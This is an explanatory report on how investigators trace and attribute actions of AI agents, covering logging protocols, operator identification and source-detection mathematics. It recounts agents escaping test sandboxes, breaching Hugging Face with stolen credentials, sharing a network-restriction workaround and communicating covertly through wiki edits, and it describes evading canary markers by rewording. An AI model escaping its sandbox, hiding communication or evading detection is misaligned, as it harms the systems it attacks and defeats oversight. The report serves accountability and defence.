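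This chain is weaker evidence than it looks, because under the standard the earlier actors are "informational only" and services are to ignore them when deciding whether to grant access. A service therefore has little reason to check that they are recorded correctly. The standard also has no common rules for building or checking the chain over several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rules. Under this draft, each job has a fixed identifier and, in the stronger versions, every actor signs its own step. The draft expires on 17 December 2026 unless renewed, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

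Even the signed chain records only that A gave B authority. It doesn't contain the instruction, so it cannot show whether B did what A asked. It also cannot include C, which acted under the bookkeeper's authority and never received a token from B.

### What the agent protocols carry

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a standard way for agents to call tools and data sources. Its version of 28 July 2026 fixes the names that tool calls use to carry the Trace Context label. Shared names let a trace run from the program the user sees, through the tool's server, to whatever that server calls next. Some software already passed the label along, but the trace would have broken where programs used different names. The protocol specifies the label's format but does not require programs to send one.

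The same version removes the session identifier that connected a series of calls to one server. A server that needs to remember earlier calls can instead give the agent a reference, such as a basket number, which the agent passes back with each later call. This may help investigators a little, because the reference now appears in the agent's transcript. The version also begins to phase out MCP's built-in logging and recommends OpenTelemetry instead, which moves operators to unfinished conventions.

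Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for messages between agents, which different organisations may run. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes it as a complement to MCP, which connects an agent to its own tools. Each A2A message has an identifier, as do the task and conversation it belongs to. Version 1.0 also lets a client list the tasks it is allowed to see in a conversation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this means a client that has lost its task identifiers can find its work again.

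The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes "opaque execution" among its principles, which means that agents can work together without revealing their plans, reasoning or tools. Companies have good reason to want this, since they may be dealing with a competitor's agent. But if agent A sends agent B a task and B's operator keeps no log, A's operator can prove only what it sent and what came back.

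Extensions fill some of the gaps. The vendor aion publishes an A2A extension that carries the Trace Context label to the receiving agent. The label travels only one way, and the receiver is supposed to match up its records in a log both sides share. Strangers' agents usually won't have such a log, though agents from two divisions of the same company may well. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes computing platform, proposes sending the identity of the user who delegated the task along with the trace. If each operator fills it in honestly, that would supply the principal, which OpenTelemetry's agent fields leave out.

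### Where the chain breaks

All of these labels travel with a request. When A calls B, the call carries A's identifiers. But when C reads a forum post that another agent wrote, C sends the request, so any label on it belongs to C's trace. The other agent's identifiers reach C only if the forum stored them with the post and returns them.

Without a log of reads, the number of possible connections grows very quickly. The July board had about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, so the number of possible pairs of a reader and a message is

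$$1{,}200 \times 70{,}000 = 84{,}000{,}000.$$

Timing rules out any pair of agent and message in which the agent had stopped before the message appeared. An agent still running at the end could have read any of the messages.

A single listing delivered the whole July board, so a log of deliveries would not have narrowed the search much. If each agent had instead opened 50 posts, one at a time, and the board had logged every opening, the investigators would have had only 60,000 pairs to consider, 1,400 times fewer. A board therefore leaves a far more useful record of who read what if it shows only titles and delivers each post on request.

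The record must also allow a step to have several origins. In an ordinary trace each step has one parent, but an agent may combine ideas from five posts. OpenTelemetry's general tracing format lets a span, its record of a step, link to any number of other spans besides its parent. A forum could stamp each post with the identifiers of the step that wrote it, and the reader's software could then add a link for every post the agent opened. These links would connect T1 to T2 in the sample without falsely recording that B had given C a task.

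An agent's memory can break the chain in the same way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which a document retrieved during a web search corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes what the agent does weeks later in an unrelated session. The later session normally has a new trace identifier, so the two sessions can be connected only if the memory includes a record of which step wrote it and what that step had read.

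### The same problem in computer security

Security researchers faced this difficulty long before there were AI agents. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) describes a method that uses a computer's record of which programs read and wrote which files to trace a suspicious file back to the point where an attacker got in. The method works poorly for programs that run for a long time. A web browser may read thousands of items in a day, and the record doesn't show which of them affected a file it later saved, so the file appears to depend on everything the browser had read until then. If several such programs exchange data, the graph of these dependencies soon connects almost everything to almost everything else, which researchers call *dependency explosion*.

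One remedy is to divide a program's activity into smaller units, as Kyu Hyung Lee, Xiangyu Zhang and Dongyan Xu did in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (2013). They observed that many long-running programs work in a loop and handle one request on each pass. An investigator who treats each pass as a separate unit can connect an output to the inputs of that pass and ignore the rest, unless data carried over from earlier passes.

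For agents, the natural equivalent is to start each task with an empty context window and log what goes into it. C's request could then depend only on what C had read for that task. But this works only if the tasks are separate. The agents in July worked on one problem for hours and kept reading the board, so most of what they had read would have been in the same unit.

Another remedy is taint tracking, in which software marks a piece of data and follows the mark through every operation that copies or transforms it. It is precise in ordinary programs, though it can slow them down considerably. The simple version does not work for language models, because each word a model writes can depend on all the text in its context window. The mark from one post would spread to everything the agent wrote afterwards. Taint tracking can still protect a system, for example by stopping an agent from sending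 money after it has read an untrusted page. But if the agent has read fifty marked posts, an investigator cannot use the marks to determine which one caused its action.

Other systems keep every connection and rank them. *NoDoze* (2019), by Wajih Ul Hassan and colleagues, scores chains of events by how unusual they are, on the reasoning that routine activity is rarely part of an attack. This could mislead someone investigating how agents were recruited, because hundreds of agents may open the same call to action, and a system that treats widely shared events as routine would rank the most influential post lower.

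*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what causes an agent's action or conclusion from what supports it as evidence. A false memory can cause an agent to act without supporting the action, and a document can support a conclusion that the agent reached in some other way. An investigator looking for the origin of an action needs to find its causes. Tools that check an agent's citations record evidential support instead, so their output makes a poor influence graph.

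### Keeping the records intact

A log is useful as evidence only if nobody could have changed it unnoticed. One common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change in the text produces a different fingerprint. The fingerprint stored with each entry covers both that entry and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

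Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values. If someone edits entry 2 in the sample, $h_2$ changes, and so do $h_3$ and $h_4$.

Someone who controls the whole log could still edit entry 2 and recalculate everything after it, or cut off the end. To prevent this, the operator can regularly sign the latest fingerprint and send it to an outside party. The signing key and the log must be out of the agents' reach. This is a realistic worry, because in July agents gained administrator rights over the store that held their messages. Few operators or researchers seem to have acted on it, since Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the systems they surveyed.

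Tamper-proofing a log does not prevent false entries. A hash chain would have preserved the false results in the July transcripts along with the real ones. The best protection is a second record that the agent does not control. If A's operator logs what A sent and B's operator logs what B received, a forger would have to alter both logs to keep them matching. The signed chains that Prasad and colleagues propose include an optional acknowledgement of this kind, which the recipient signs to confirm that it accepted responsibility for the step.

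Nothing in the Trace Context label is signed, so an agent can copy another job's trace identifier and make its own work appear to belong to that job. An investigator should treat a trace identifier from another operator as a lead to check against that operator's records.

### Cost, retention and privacy

Because full logs are expensive, many operators keep only a sample. W3C warns that recording every request becomes prohibitively expensive under heavy load, but that recording only some of them results in broken traces. The damage is worse when each program decides for itself. If three operators each keep a random half of their steps, they will hold all three steps of only one chain in eight:

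$$0.5^3 = 0.125$$

Sampling whole traces avoids this, because each trace is then either complete or absent, but it is still a poor choice for investigating rare disasters. An operator that keeps one trace in a hundred has a 99% chance of discarding the one an investigator needs.

A log can often keep every step in less space by storing repeated text only once. Each listing of the July board is 14 megabytes, so storing a separate copy for each of 1,200 agents would take about 17 gigabytes, and agents may list a board many times. If the log stores each version of the board once, an agent's entry needs only the version number.

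How long to keep records depends on how long harm takes to discover. By the time OpenAI traced the July attack to its agents, their notes from May were gone. Attacks through an agent's memory may take weeks to show, so logs deleted after a few days will often be missing the start of the attack.

Longer retention makes the privacy problem worse. The text an agent receives may include its user's address, medical history or passwords, and a log that follows an instruction between companies could spread this information to every company involved. An operator can limit the exposure by keeping the text and sharing only its fingerprint. In a later dispute, the operator can produce the text, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. Short instructions are easy to guess, so the operator should add a secret random value before calculating the fingerprint. This also makes deletion easier,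 because the operator can erase the text and the random value while leaving the rest of the chain intact.

The Kube Agentic Networking proposal also lets operators obscure the user's identifier. If each person always gets the same substitute identifier, an investigator can still follow the steps and only needs to ask the operator for the person's name at the end.

### What the rules require

None of the main laws and standards on agent records requires an operator to link its log to the log of another operator's agent.

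The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep logs. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. These requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

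Even when they apply, the articles will not cover most of the boiler case. An agent that books repairs is unlikely to count as high-risk, and Article 12 concerns the events of one system at a time. It gives a detailed list of what to record only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so it probably would not cover a test like the one OpenAI ran in July.

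The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was in draft in 2025. Such a standard could give operators a common list of events to record, but it binds nobody unless a law or contract refers to it.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Anita Srinivasan notes in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* (2026) that the initiative treats the identity and authentication of agents as a core research priority. It may eventually help an investigator identify whose agent C is, but it does not require anyone to log what C reads. Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. According to Srinivasan, it was the first government framework aimed specifically at agents, but companies are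 not required to follow it.

Srinivasan argues that much of the technology is already taking shape but "the legal mandate to deploy it" is missing. She proposes that regulators require a record at every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. This would help when agents delegate across companies, where an operator may not know which agents worked on its behalf. The record should also name the operator, since the company that built C's model may know nothing about the bookkeeper. Her rule would cover the task A gave B but not C's reading of the post, because nobody handed C anything. To catch recruitment, a rule would have to require forums and other shared channels to log who opened what.

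## Identifying who runs an agent

Even if a forum logged every reader, an investigator would have only account names, internet addresses and times. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to identify the operator from such records. The people an agent harms can see what it did, but not the account that its model runs on. The vendor, which hosts the model, has the account and the text going in and out, but can't see what the agent does elsewhere. In the boiler case, the repair company has a flood of requests without names. A vendor has the tenant's account and her instruction, but these are among perhaps millions of other sessions, and the vendor has no reason to look for them.

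Investigators can identify who runs an agent through legal orders, payment records and server logs, as they do for human attackers. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for a single incident, but they worry that each case needs its own inquiry across several organisations, and that agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

### Five days in July

Hugging Face did not identify the operator of the July attack from its own records. The attacker worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and sent commands through public services, which left few lasting addresses to trace. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face guessed that the attack software was built on a tool for security research. The guess was close, since the agents were taking a hacking test. The company thought the model might be either a hosted model with its safeguards broken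 or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, as an ordinary customer asking whether the attacker had reached any of its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity around OpenAI's package store. Staff connected it to an ExploitGym run but saw no link to Hugging Face. They also discovered that agents had been keeping files in somebody's account on an outside storage service.

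On 20 July, they found the Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and contacted the company again to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and said its own investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account. OpenAI made the matter public the next day.

The matching credentials prompted the connection, but the other two matches were better evidence. Two unrelated attackers can hold the same leaked credential. It is much harder to explain by coincidence why both companies found the same storage account and the name of a server inside OpenAI.

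The identification also depended partly on luck. OpenAI reports that the activity that triggered the alert was aimed at OpenAI's infrastructure and contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might not have looked in the storage account for some time, and Hugging Face had not identified OpenAI from the hostname.

Learning who ran the agents changed how Hugging Face saw the attack. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement as the work of an unknown attacker. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

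Other victims had to wait for the operator to tell them. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners. CPO Magazine reported in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked Australia's national health portal in June and that the government had only just found out.

### The posts on DSEWiki

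Outsiders can sometimes identify an operator that has not come forward. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) documents about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites. Most were on DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents used the wiki to share answers to timed tasks that involved looking things up online. Some of the researchers worked for the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety organisation.

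The agents were apparently supposed to read the web without writing to it. A GET request, the kind a browser sends to read a page, is not meant to change anything on a website, but the old software behind DSEWiki also accepts edits that way. To find the posts, the researchers asked the AI model Kimi K3 which kinds of software have this loophole, and its answers included early wikis (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

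They had several kinds of evidence about who ran the agents:

- **Names.** Many of the agents used names that referred to OpenAI. This is weak evidence, as it was on the July board, and these agents also impersonated the site's moderators.
- **Addresses.** About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026). Azure rents computers to a great many customers, so this fits OpenAI but hardly singles it out.
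- **A shared workaround.** One agent posted a trick for getting past its sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed that the trick had worked. This suggests that both ran in the same kind of sandbox, though not whose sandbox it was.
- **Visitors.** Addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, and on 22 June they abruptly stopped, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

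The visits are the strongest evidence. OpenAI staff might have looked at another company's agents out of curiosity, but they could hardly have switched them off. The agents could still have stopped by coincidence, so Von Arx and colleagues were right to say only that the agents appeared to be OpenAI's.

A day later, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It is therefore well established who ran the agents, but not what instruction they were given. The researchers had only what the agents wrote on the wiki, not the agents' reasoning or prompts, and could not tell whether the tasks were for training or testing.

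Attribution is much weaker for the other sites found since. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September. Most of the finds were small, much of the activity had not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers had not connected most of the newer sites to any company.

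One of these leads, an access key, could easily have pointed to the wrong person. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to query an FBI site of public crime statistics. The queries, including one user's key, ended up in a public log at Vanderbilt University. An investigator who traced that key to its owner would have found someone who had carelessly exposed it but had nothing to do with the agents.

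### Marking what the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues propose a four-step protocol for finding the operator without relying on luck. Someone puts a distinctive marker, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it. If the agent passes the text to a hosted model, the marker appears in the vendor's logs next to the account that paid for the call.

1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, receives a complaint and places a marker in the agent's path. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply write to it. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the marker there.
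2. The authority notes when the agent read the marker, and sends the marker and a narrow time window to each vendor that takes part.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. The authority sees nothing of the sessions that don't match.
4. The vendor reviews the matches, which lead to accounts. It can then warn or suspend an operator, or hand over the details through a legal process.

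The simplest marker is a string that occurs nowhere else, such as a made-up reference number. An ordinary text search will find it if it reaches the model intact, and in the tests the search found every string that did. Some strings are lost first, for instance when the agent's software summarises a page before the model sees it. Strings in filenames and visible text got through more often than those in hidden fields.

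An operator who wants to stay hidden can have a program reword everything before it reaches the vendor, which destroys exact strings. For this case Chocron and colleagues use properties of the text that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or a web page's purpose. Each property is common, so the authority picks a secret set $K$ of $k$ properties at random and works them all into the text. If $F$ is the set of properties that the vendor detects in a session, the session counts as a match when

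$$|F \cap K| \ge m,$$

where $m$ is a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more of the sessions that really were marked.

Chocron and colleagues tested this on computer-generated conversations, real web pages and an agent that attempted hacking exercises. The table gives results for sets of five properties, with a threshold of three for conversations and four for the other two. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator's program has the whole list of possible properties, but not the secret set, and changes every listed property it finds.

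| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking sessions | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low false-match rate in the last column matters, because a vendor searches many sessions at once. If 100,000 conversations are active in the window, a rate of 1.5% produces 1,500 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting, with nine properties and a threshold of six, cuts this to about 200 but finds only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the output as a ranked list for people to review.

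The authority could shorten the list by marking several exchanges with the same agent, using a new secret set each time. If false matches were independent, three rounds would leave

$$100{,}000 \times 0.015^3 \approx 0.3$$

false matches on average, and the right session would match in all three rounds about 90% of the time. In practice there would be more false matches, because some sessions contain many of the properties. The hacking tests show signs of this. An unmarked session there had on average 6.3 of 28 properties, or 22.5%. If the properties occurred independently, the chance of finding at least four out of five would be

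$$5 \times 0.225^4 \times 0.775 + 0.225^5 \approx 1.1\%.$$

The measured rate was about three times higher, though it came from only 150 sessions.

Evading detection can make an agent less useful to its operator. With nine properties per conversation, targeted rewriting made messages more than twice as long and lost 28% of the names in them, yet the vendor still found 84.7% of the marked conversations. In one set of hacking tests, rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. But these tests used more properties than those in the table, so nobody has measured how much damage an operator would have to accept to get detection down to 19.2%. A scammer might accept a lot. The results for web pages and hacking may also somewhat overstate how well detection works, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the detector more to analyze.

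The protocol assumes that the vendor is honest, keeps logs that connect each session to an account, and answers requests. The authority must also know roughly when the agent read the marker. The search may have to continue beyond the account, which could be stolen or belong to a firm that runs agents for its customers.

The protocol fails completely when the operator runs the model on its own hardware. The marker still reaches the model, but the operator under investigation holds the only log. Organisations with enough computing power can already run models this way. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse the July attack after the safeguards on commercial models blocked the analysis. An operator who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can still be traced, because the company has accounts and can keep logs.

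The July attack would also have been traceable if OpenAI had searched its internal test runs as well as its customers' sessions. Chocron and colleagues allow any sufficiently long and unusual text the agent has read to serve as a marker. Hugging Face could therefore have sent vendors some of the text its servers had returned to the attacker, with the times, even after the attack. The replaced credentials accidentally served a similar purpose.

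### Identity assigned in advance

Operators could instead label their agents before anything goes wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information such as whom to contact if the instance malfunctions. A registry would connect identifiers to operators, much as a vehicle registry connects number plates to owners.

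An identifier that anybody can copy proves little, as the names on DSEWiki show. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a signed delegation. The user proves who they are to an identity provider and authorises a particular agent to do specific things. The agent carries a token recording this, with a digital signature that others can check but cannot forge without the signer's secret key. In the boiler case, the repair company could require such a token with every request to its website. The company would then know at once that one bookkeeper's agent was sending 90% of the requests, and could block that agent or contact its operator.

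This would work for models on private hardware, because the website checks the token and doesn't need to know where the model runs. It also produces a name without anyone having to search logs. But it identifies only agents that carry a token, so websites would have to turn away the rest. An old wiki that hardly anybody maintains is unlikely to do this, and the agents on DSEWiki had looked for that kind of site.

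Tokens would probably not have helped much in July either. OpenAI did not intend its agents to reach the internet, so it had no reason to give them an identity there, and the agents got into Hugging Face with other people's credentials. A signature proves only that somebody used a key, so an agent that signs with a stolen key will appear to belong to the key's owner.

Assigned identity also threatens privacy. People can now read about an illness or a trade union without giving their name to the website, and they would lose that anonymity if their agents had to identify themselves everywhere. A registry of who runs which agent would attract hackers and repressive governments.

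One reply is to use pseudonyms, like the substitute identifiers that Kube Agentic Networking proposes for logs, and have the registry release the name only under a court order. If the agent used a different pseudonym on each site, the sites could not combine their records to track it. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) goes further and describes credentials that let people prove they are real without revealing who they are. People could also use these credentials to vouch for an agent, which would make it harder for one person to pose as thousands. But a credential could lead an investigator to the operator only if some party could connect it to a name, and that party would become the new target for hackers and governments.

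Another reply is to require identification only when an agent posts, pays or signs something. This seems a sensible compromise, since it leaves private reading alone and covers many of the actions that harm others. Websites would have to enforce it carefully, because the agents on DSEWiki posted through requests meant for reading.

Chocron and colleagues present their protocol as an alternative to making ordinary operators register or identify themselves, but it has privacy problems too. Vendors must keep records of what everyone's agents read, at least for a while, and each false match puts an innocent account holder under suspicion. A government could also plant a marker on a dissident's website and ask vendors which accounts had sent agents to read it. Chocron and colleagues answer that vendors should accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they accept,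 and keep a record for audit. These safeguards would restrain a careless police force but offer little protection where the government itself decides what counts as legitimate.

### When a person is behind the post

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and credit agents with something a person wrote or prompted. In early 2026, screenshots of Moltbook posts that seemed to show AI agents becoming conscious made headlines around the world. Li recounts that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. Moltbook also let anyone with an API key, the password a program uses, post as a registered agent.

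Li's method for detecting human influence uses the timing of posts. Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check the site and perhaps post. When a person prompts the agent in between, the rhythm becomes irregular. Li measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation $s$ of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean $\bar{x}$:

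$$CV = \frac{s}{\bar{x}}$$

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes, and another leaves gaps of 2, 5, 110 and 3 minutes. Both average 30 minutes, but the first has a coefficient of variation of about 0.02 and the second about 1.5. Li treats agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced.

In a dataset of 55,932 agents, Li's method classed 15.3% of the active ones as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% as in between. Li also examined six episodes that attracted wide attention. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, and at least three began with accounts whose timing was irregular.

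*Agents in the Wild* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the timing of activity on Moltbook, which peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. This suggests that people were starting or prompting most of the agents, but it is weaker evidence because an agent on a laptop also stops when its owner closes the lid. The study also found that half of the posts that drew comments got the first one within 16 seconds, so people were probably not typing most of those comments.

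Timing can mislead investigators about whether a person is directing an agent. An agent that reacts to news will post irregularly even if nobody is prompting it. If a person writes "start a religion" into an agent's configuration file and then leaves the agent alone, it will post regularly and Li's method will class it as autonomous. An investigator who wants to know where the idea came from would still have to find the operator and read the file.

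## Finding the source when records are incomplete

Even an investigator who knows who runs each agent may not know which agent started a joint action. In July the investigators had transcripts to check, but in other cases the transcripts will be gone or operators will refuse to hand them over. The investigator may then know only which agents took part and which of them could contact one another. Mathematicians have studied this problem for rumours, epidemics and computer viruses, and have found that the pattern of contacts can narrow the search considerably but rarely identifies the source.

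### Counting the ways it could have spread

Suppose five agents, a to e, have all sent a company the same complaint. The only links between them are a–b, b–c, b–d and d–e, and the idea spread along these links from one agent to the rest.

If b was first, the others could have joined in any of the 12 orders that put d before e, because e could hear of the idea only from d. If e was first, d and then b had to follow, and a and c could have joined last in either order, which gives two possible orders. Without other evidence, b is a better guess than e because the idea could have spread from b in more ways.

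Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, call this number of orders an agent's *rumour centrality*. For a network without loops, which mathematicians call a tree, the score of a candidate $v$ among $n$ agents is

$$R(v) = \frac{n!}{\prod_{u} T_u^v}.$$

Here $T_u^v$ is the size of agent $u$'s subtree when $v$ is the starting point. It counts $u$ itself and every agent that the idea could reach only through $u$. With b as the starting point, b's own subtree has five agents, d's has two (d and e), and the other three have one each, so

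$$R(b) = \frac{5!}{5 \times 2 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1} = \frac{120}{10} = 12.$$

| Candidate | Product of subtree sizes | Score | Share of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 × 4 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 40 | 3 | 11% |
| b | 5 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 10 | 12 | 43% |
| c | 5 × 4 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 40 | 3 | 11% |
| d | 5 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 15 | 8 | 29% |
| e | 5 × 4 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 60 | 2 | 7% |

A quicker way to find the top candidate is to look for the agent from which no branch contains more than half the group. The largest branch from b has two agents, while the largest from d has three.

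The last column gives the probability that each agent was the source, but only under strict conditions. There must be one source, and the investigator must have no reason to suspect any participant more than another before seeing the pattern. The full contact network, including agents that did not take part, must be an infinite tree in which every agent has the same number of contacts. The time a message takes to cross a link must follow the same exponential distribution on every link, so the time already waited does not affect how much longer the message will take. Under these conditions, every possible order is equally likely, so the score is proportional to the true likelihood.

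When agents have different numbers of contacts, the score is biased towards the best connected. In one of Shah and Zaman's examples, a hub has four contacts who all joined, and each of them has one other contact who did not. The hub's score is four times that of any one of its contacts, but the exact calculation makes it only twice as likely to be the source. An investigator relying on the score could therefore mistake a busy coordinator for the originator. Shah and Zaman correct for this by multiplying each score by the probability of one typical order of spread, which gives the right answer in this example but only an approximation in general.

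The method does not help with a shared channel, because every agent on a message board can reach every other. All 1,200 agents on the July board would get the same score. The method is better suited to agents that send each other direct messages, or to boards that log who opened which post.

### How often the top candidate is right

Even if all the conditions hold, the top candidate is usually not the source. When the agents form a line, with two contacts each, the chance that the top candidate is the source falls towards zero as the group grows. With three contacts each it settles at 25%. Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, worked out the figure for any number of contacts and found that it never gets far above this. As the number of contacts grows, it approaches

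$$1 - \ln 2 \approx 30.7\%.$$

The chance of identifying the source cannot exceed one half. Once the first agent has told a second, both have the same number of other contacts left to tell. Their positions are then symmetric, so the later pattern cannot show which of them was first.

When the top candidate is wrong, it is usually another early participant. With three contacts per agent, Shah and Zaman's formula for the chance that the top candidate was the $k$-th agent to join simplifies to

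$$P(k) = \frac{k}{2^{k+1}}.$$

This gives 25% for the first agent, 25% for the second, 19% for the third and 12.5% for the fourth. The top candidate is therefore one of the first four about 81% of the time, even in a group of thousands. That is far too weak a basis for blaming anyone, but it would help an investigator who can obtain only a few transcripts decide which to ask for.

The method does much better in networks where the number of agents grows slowly with distance from the source, and at a similar rate in every direction. In these networks, the chance of identifying the source approaches 100% as the group grows. Such a network would look more like a street grid than a social network, so few groups of agents are likely to have this structure.

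Khim and Loh (2015), in *Confidence Sets for the Source of a Diffusion in Regular Trees*, asked how many suspects an investigator would need to list to be, say, 95% sure of including the source. If every agent has the same number of contacts, and at least three, the list does not have to grow as more agents join. Their theorem does not give the actual length of the list, because it leaves constants unspecified.

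Khim and Loh also describe a network in which the list of suspects fails. Suppose an action starts among a company's agents, which have three contacts each, and crosses a single link into a public forum where each agent has fifty. Soon nearly all the participants are in the forum. As the action grows, the method becomes almost certain to rank the agent through which the action entered the forum above the true source. Khim and Loh propose analysing the two communities separately and listing suspects from both. This makes the list longer, and the investigator has to know the boundary between the communities.

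Investigators' data may also contain false links, for instance when an agent received a message but ignored it. In *Finding Adam in noisy trees*, Devroye, Lugosi and Maitra (2026) studied networks in which each newcomer joins through a randomly chosen earlier member, and then added false links at random. They proved that a list of fixed length still works if the average number of false links per member grows more slowly than the logarithm of the network's size. Their method discards members with few links, keeps the largest connected group that remains and lists its most central members. It works because early members have had the most time to gain real links, while the false links are spread roughly evenly across all members.

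This result would not help an investigation of the July board if the only records were of deliveries, because those records would link each reader to every agent that had posted. The theorem also covers only links added by mistake, not real links that are missing.

### What times and directions add

Good logs from a few agents can make up for poor or missing logs from many others. *Locating the Source of Diffusion in Large-Scale Networks* (Pinto, Thiran and Vetterli, 2012) assumes that an investigator knows the network and that some observers in it recorded when the message first arrived and which contact sent it. Knowing the sender rules out whole branches of the network, and the arrival times help to choose among the remaining possible sources.

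Suppose only a and e in the example above kept logs, and a message takes about ten minutes to cross a link. Nobody knows when the action began, so only the difference between the two arrival times is useful. If b was the source, a received the message after about 10 minutes and e after about 20, a difference of 10 minutes. If d was the source, e received it about 10 minutes before a. But c would produce the same difference as b, since a message from c reaches both a and e through b. A log from c would distinguish the two, because c would have the message before a if c was the source, and at about the same time as a if b was.

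For a tree in which delays vary around a known average in a bell curve, the best choice is the candidate $s$ with the highest value of

$$\mu_s^{T}\,\Lambda^{-1}\left(d - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_s\right).$$

In this formula, $d$ is the list of observed time differences and $\mu_s$ is the list expected if $s$ were the source. The matrix $\Lambda$ describes how much the differences vary, individually and together. It gives less weight to observers at the end of long routes, whose arrival times are less predictable.

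In simulated networks of 100 members, Pinto and colleagues could identify the source 90% of the time by observing the best-connected 4% to 34% of members, depending on the type of network. When they chose observers at random, they needed 25% to 49%. They also tested the method on a cholera outbreak in South Africa in 2000. Using data from a fifth of the communities, their estimate was on average less than four links from the first community to report cases, which may not have been where the outbreak began.

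Agents will probably be harder to trace than these simulated networks, where delays were fairly regular, with an average four times the standard deviation. An agent may read a board every few minutes for an hour and then ignore it for the rest of the day. It may also read a message long before acting on it, so the time of its first action is a poor estimate of when the message arrived. But an agent that starts several joint actions is easier to find, because the irregular delays average out. Pinto and colleagues show that the accuracy lost to irregular delays shrinks exponentially with the number of actions observed.

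Little published work from 2025 or 2026 applies source detection to language-model agents. The closest match is *PropGuard* (2026), which describes a system for tracing harmful messages through a group of agents. In one worked case, eight agents exchanged messages over three rounds, and three of them were attackers with poisoned memories. A neural network rated each agent's risk. By the last round, three honest agents that the attackers had influenced scored higher (0.989 to 0.998) than the attackers (0.817 to 0.839), so selecting the agents with the highest scores would have identified the victims as the source.

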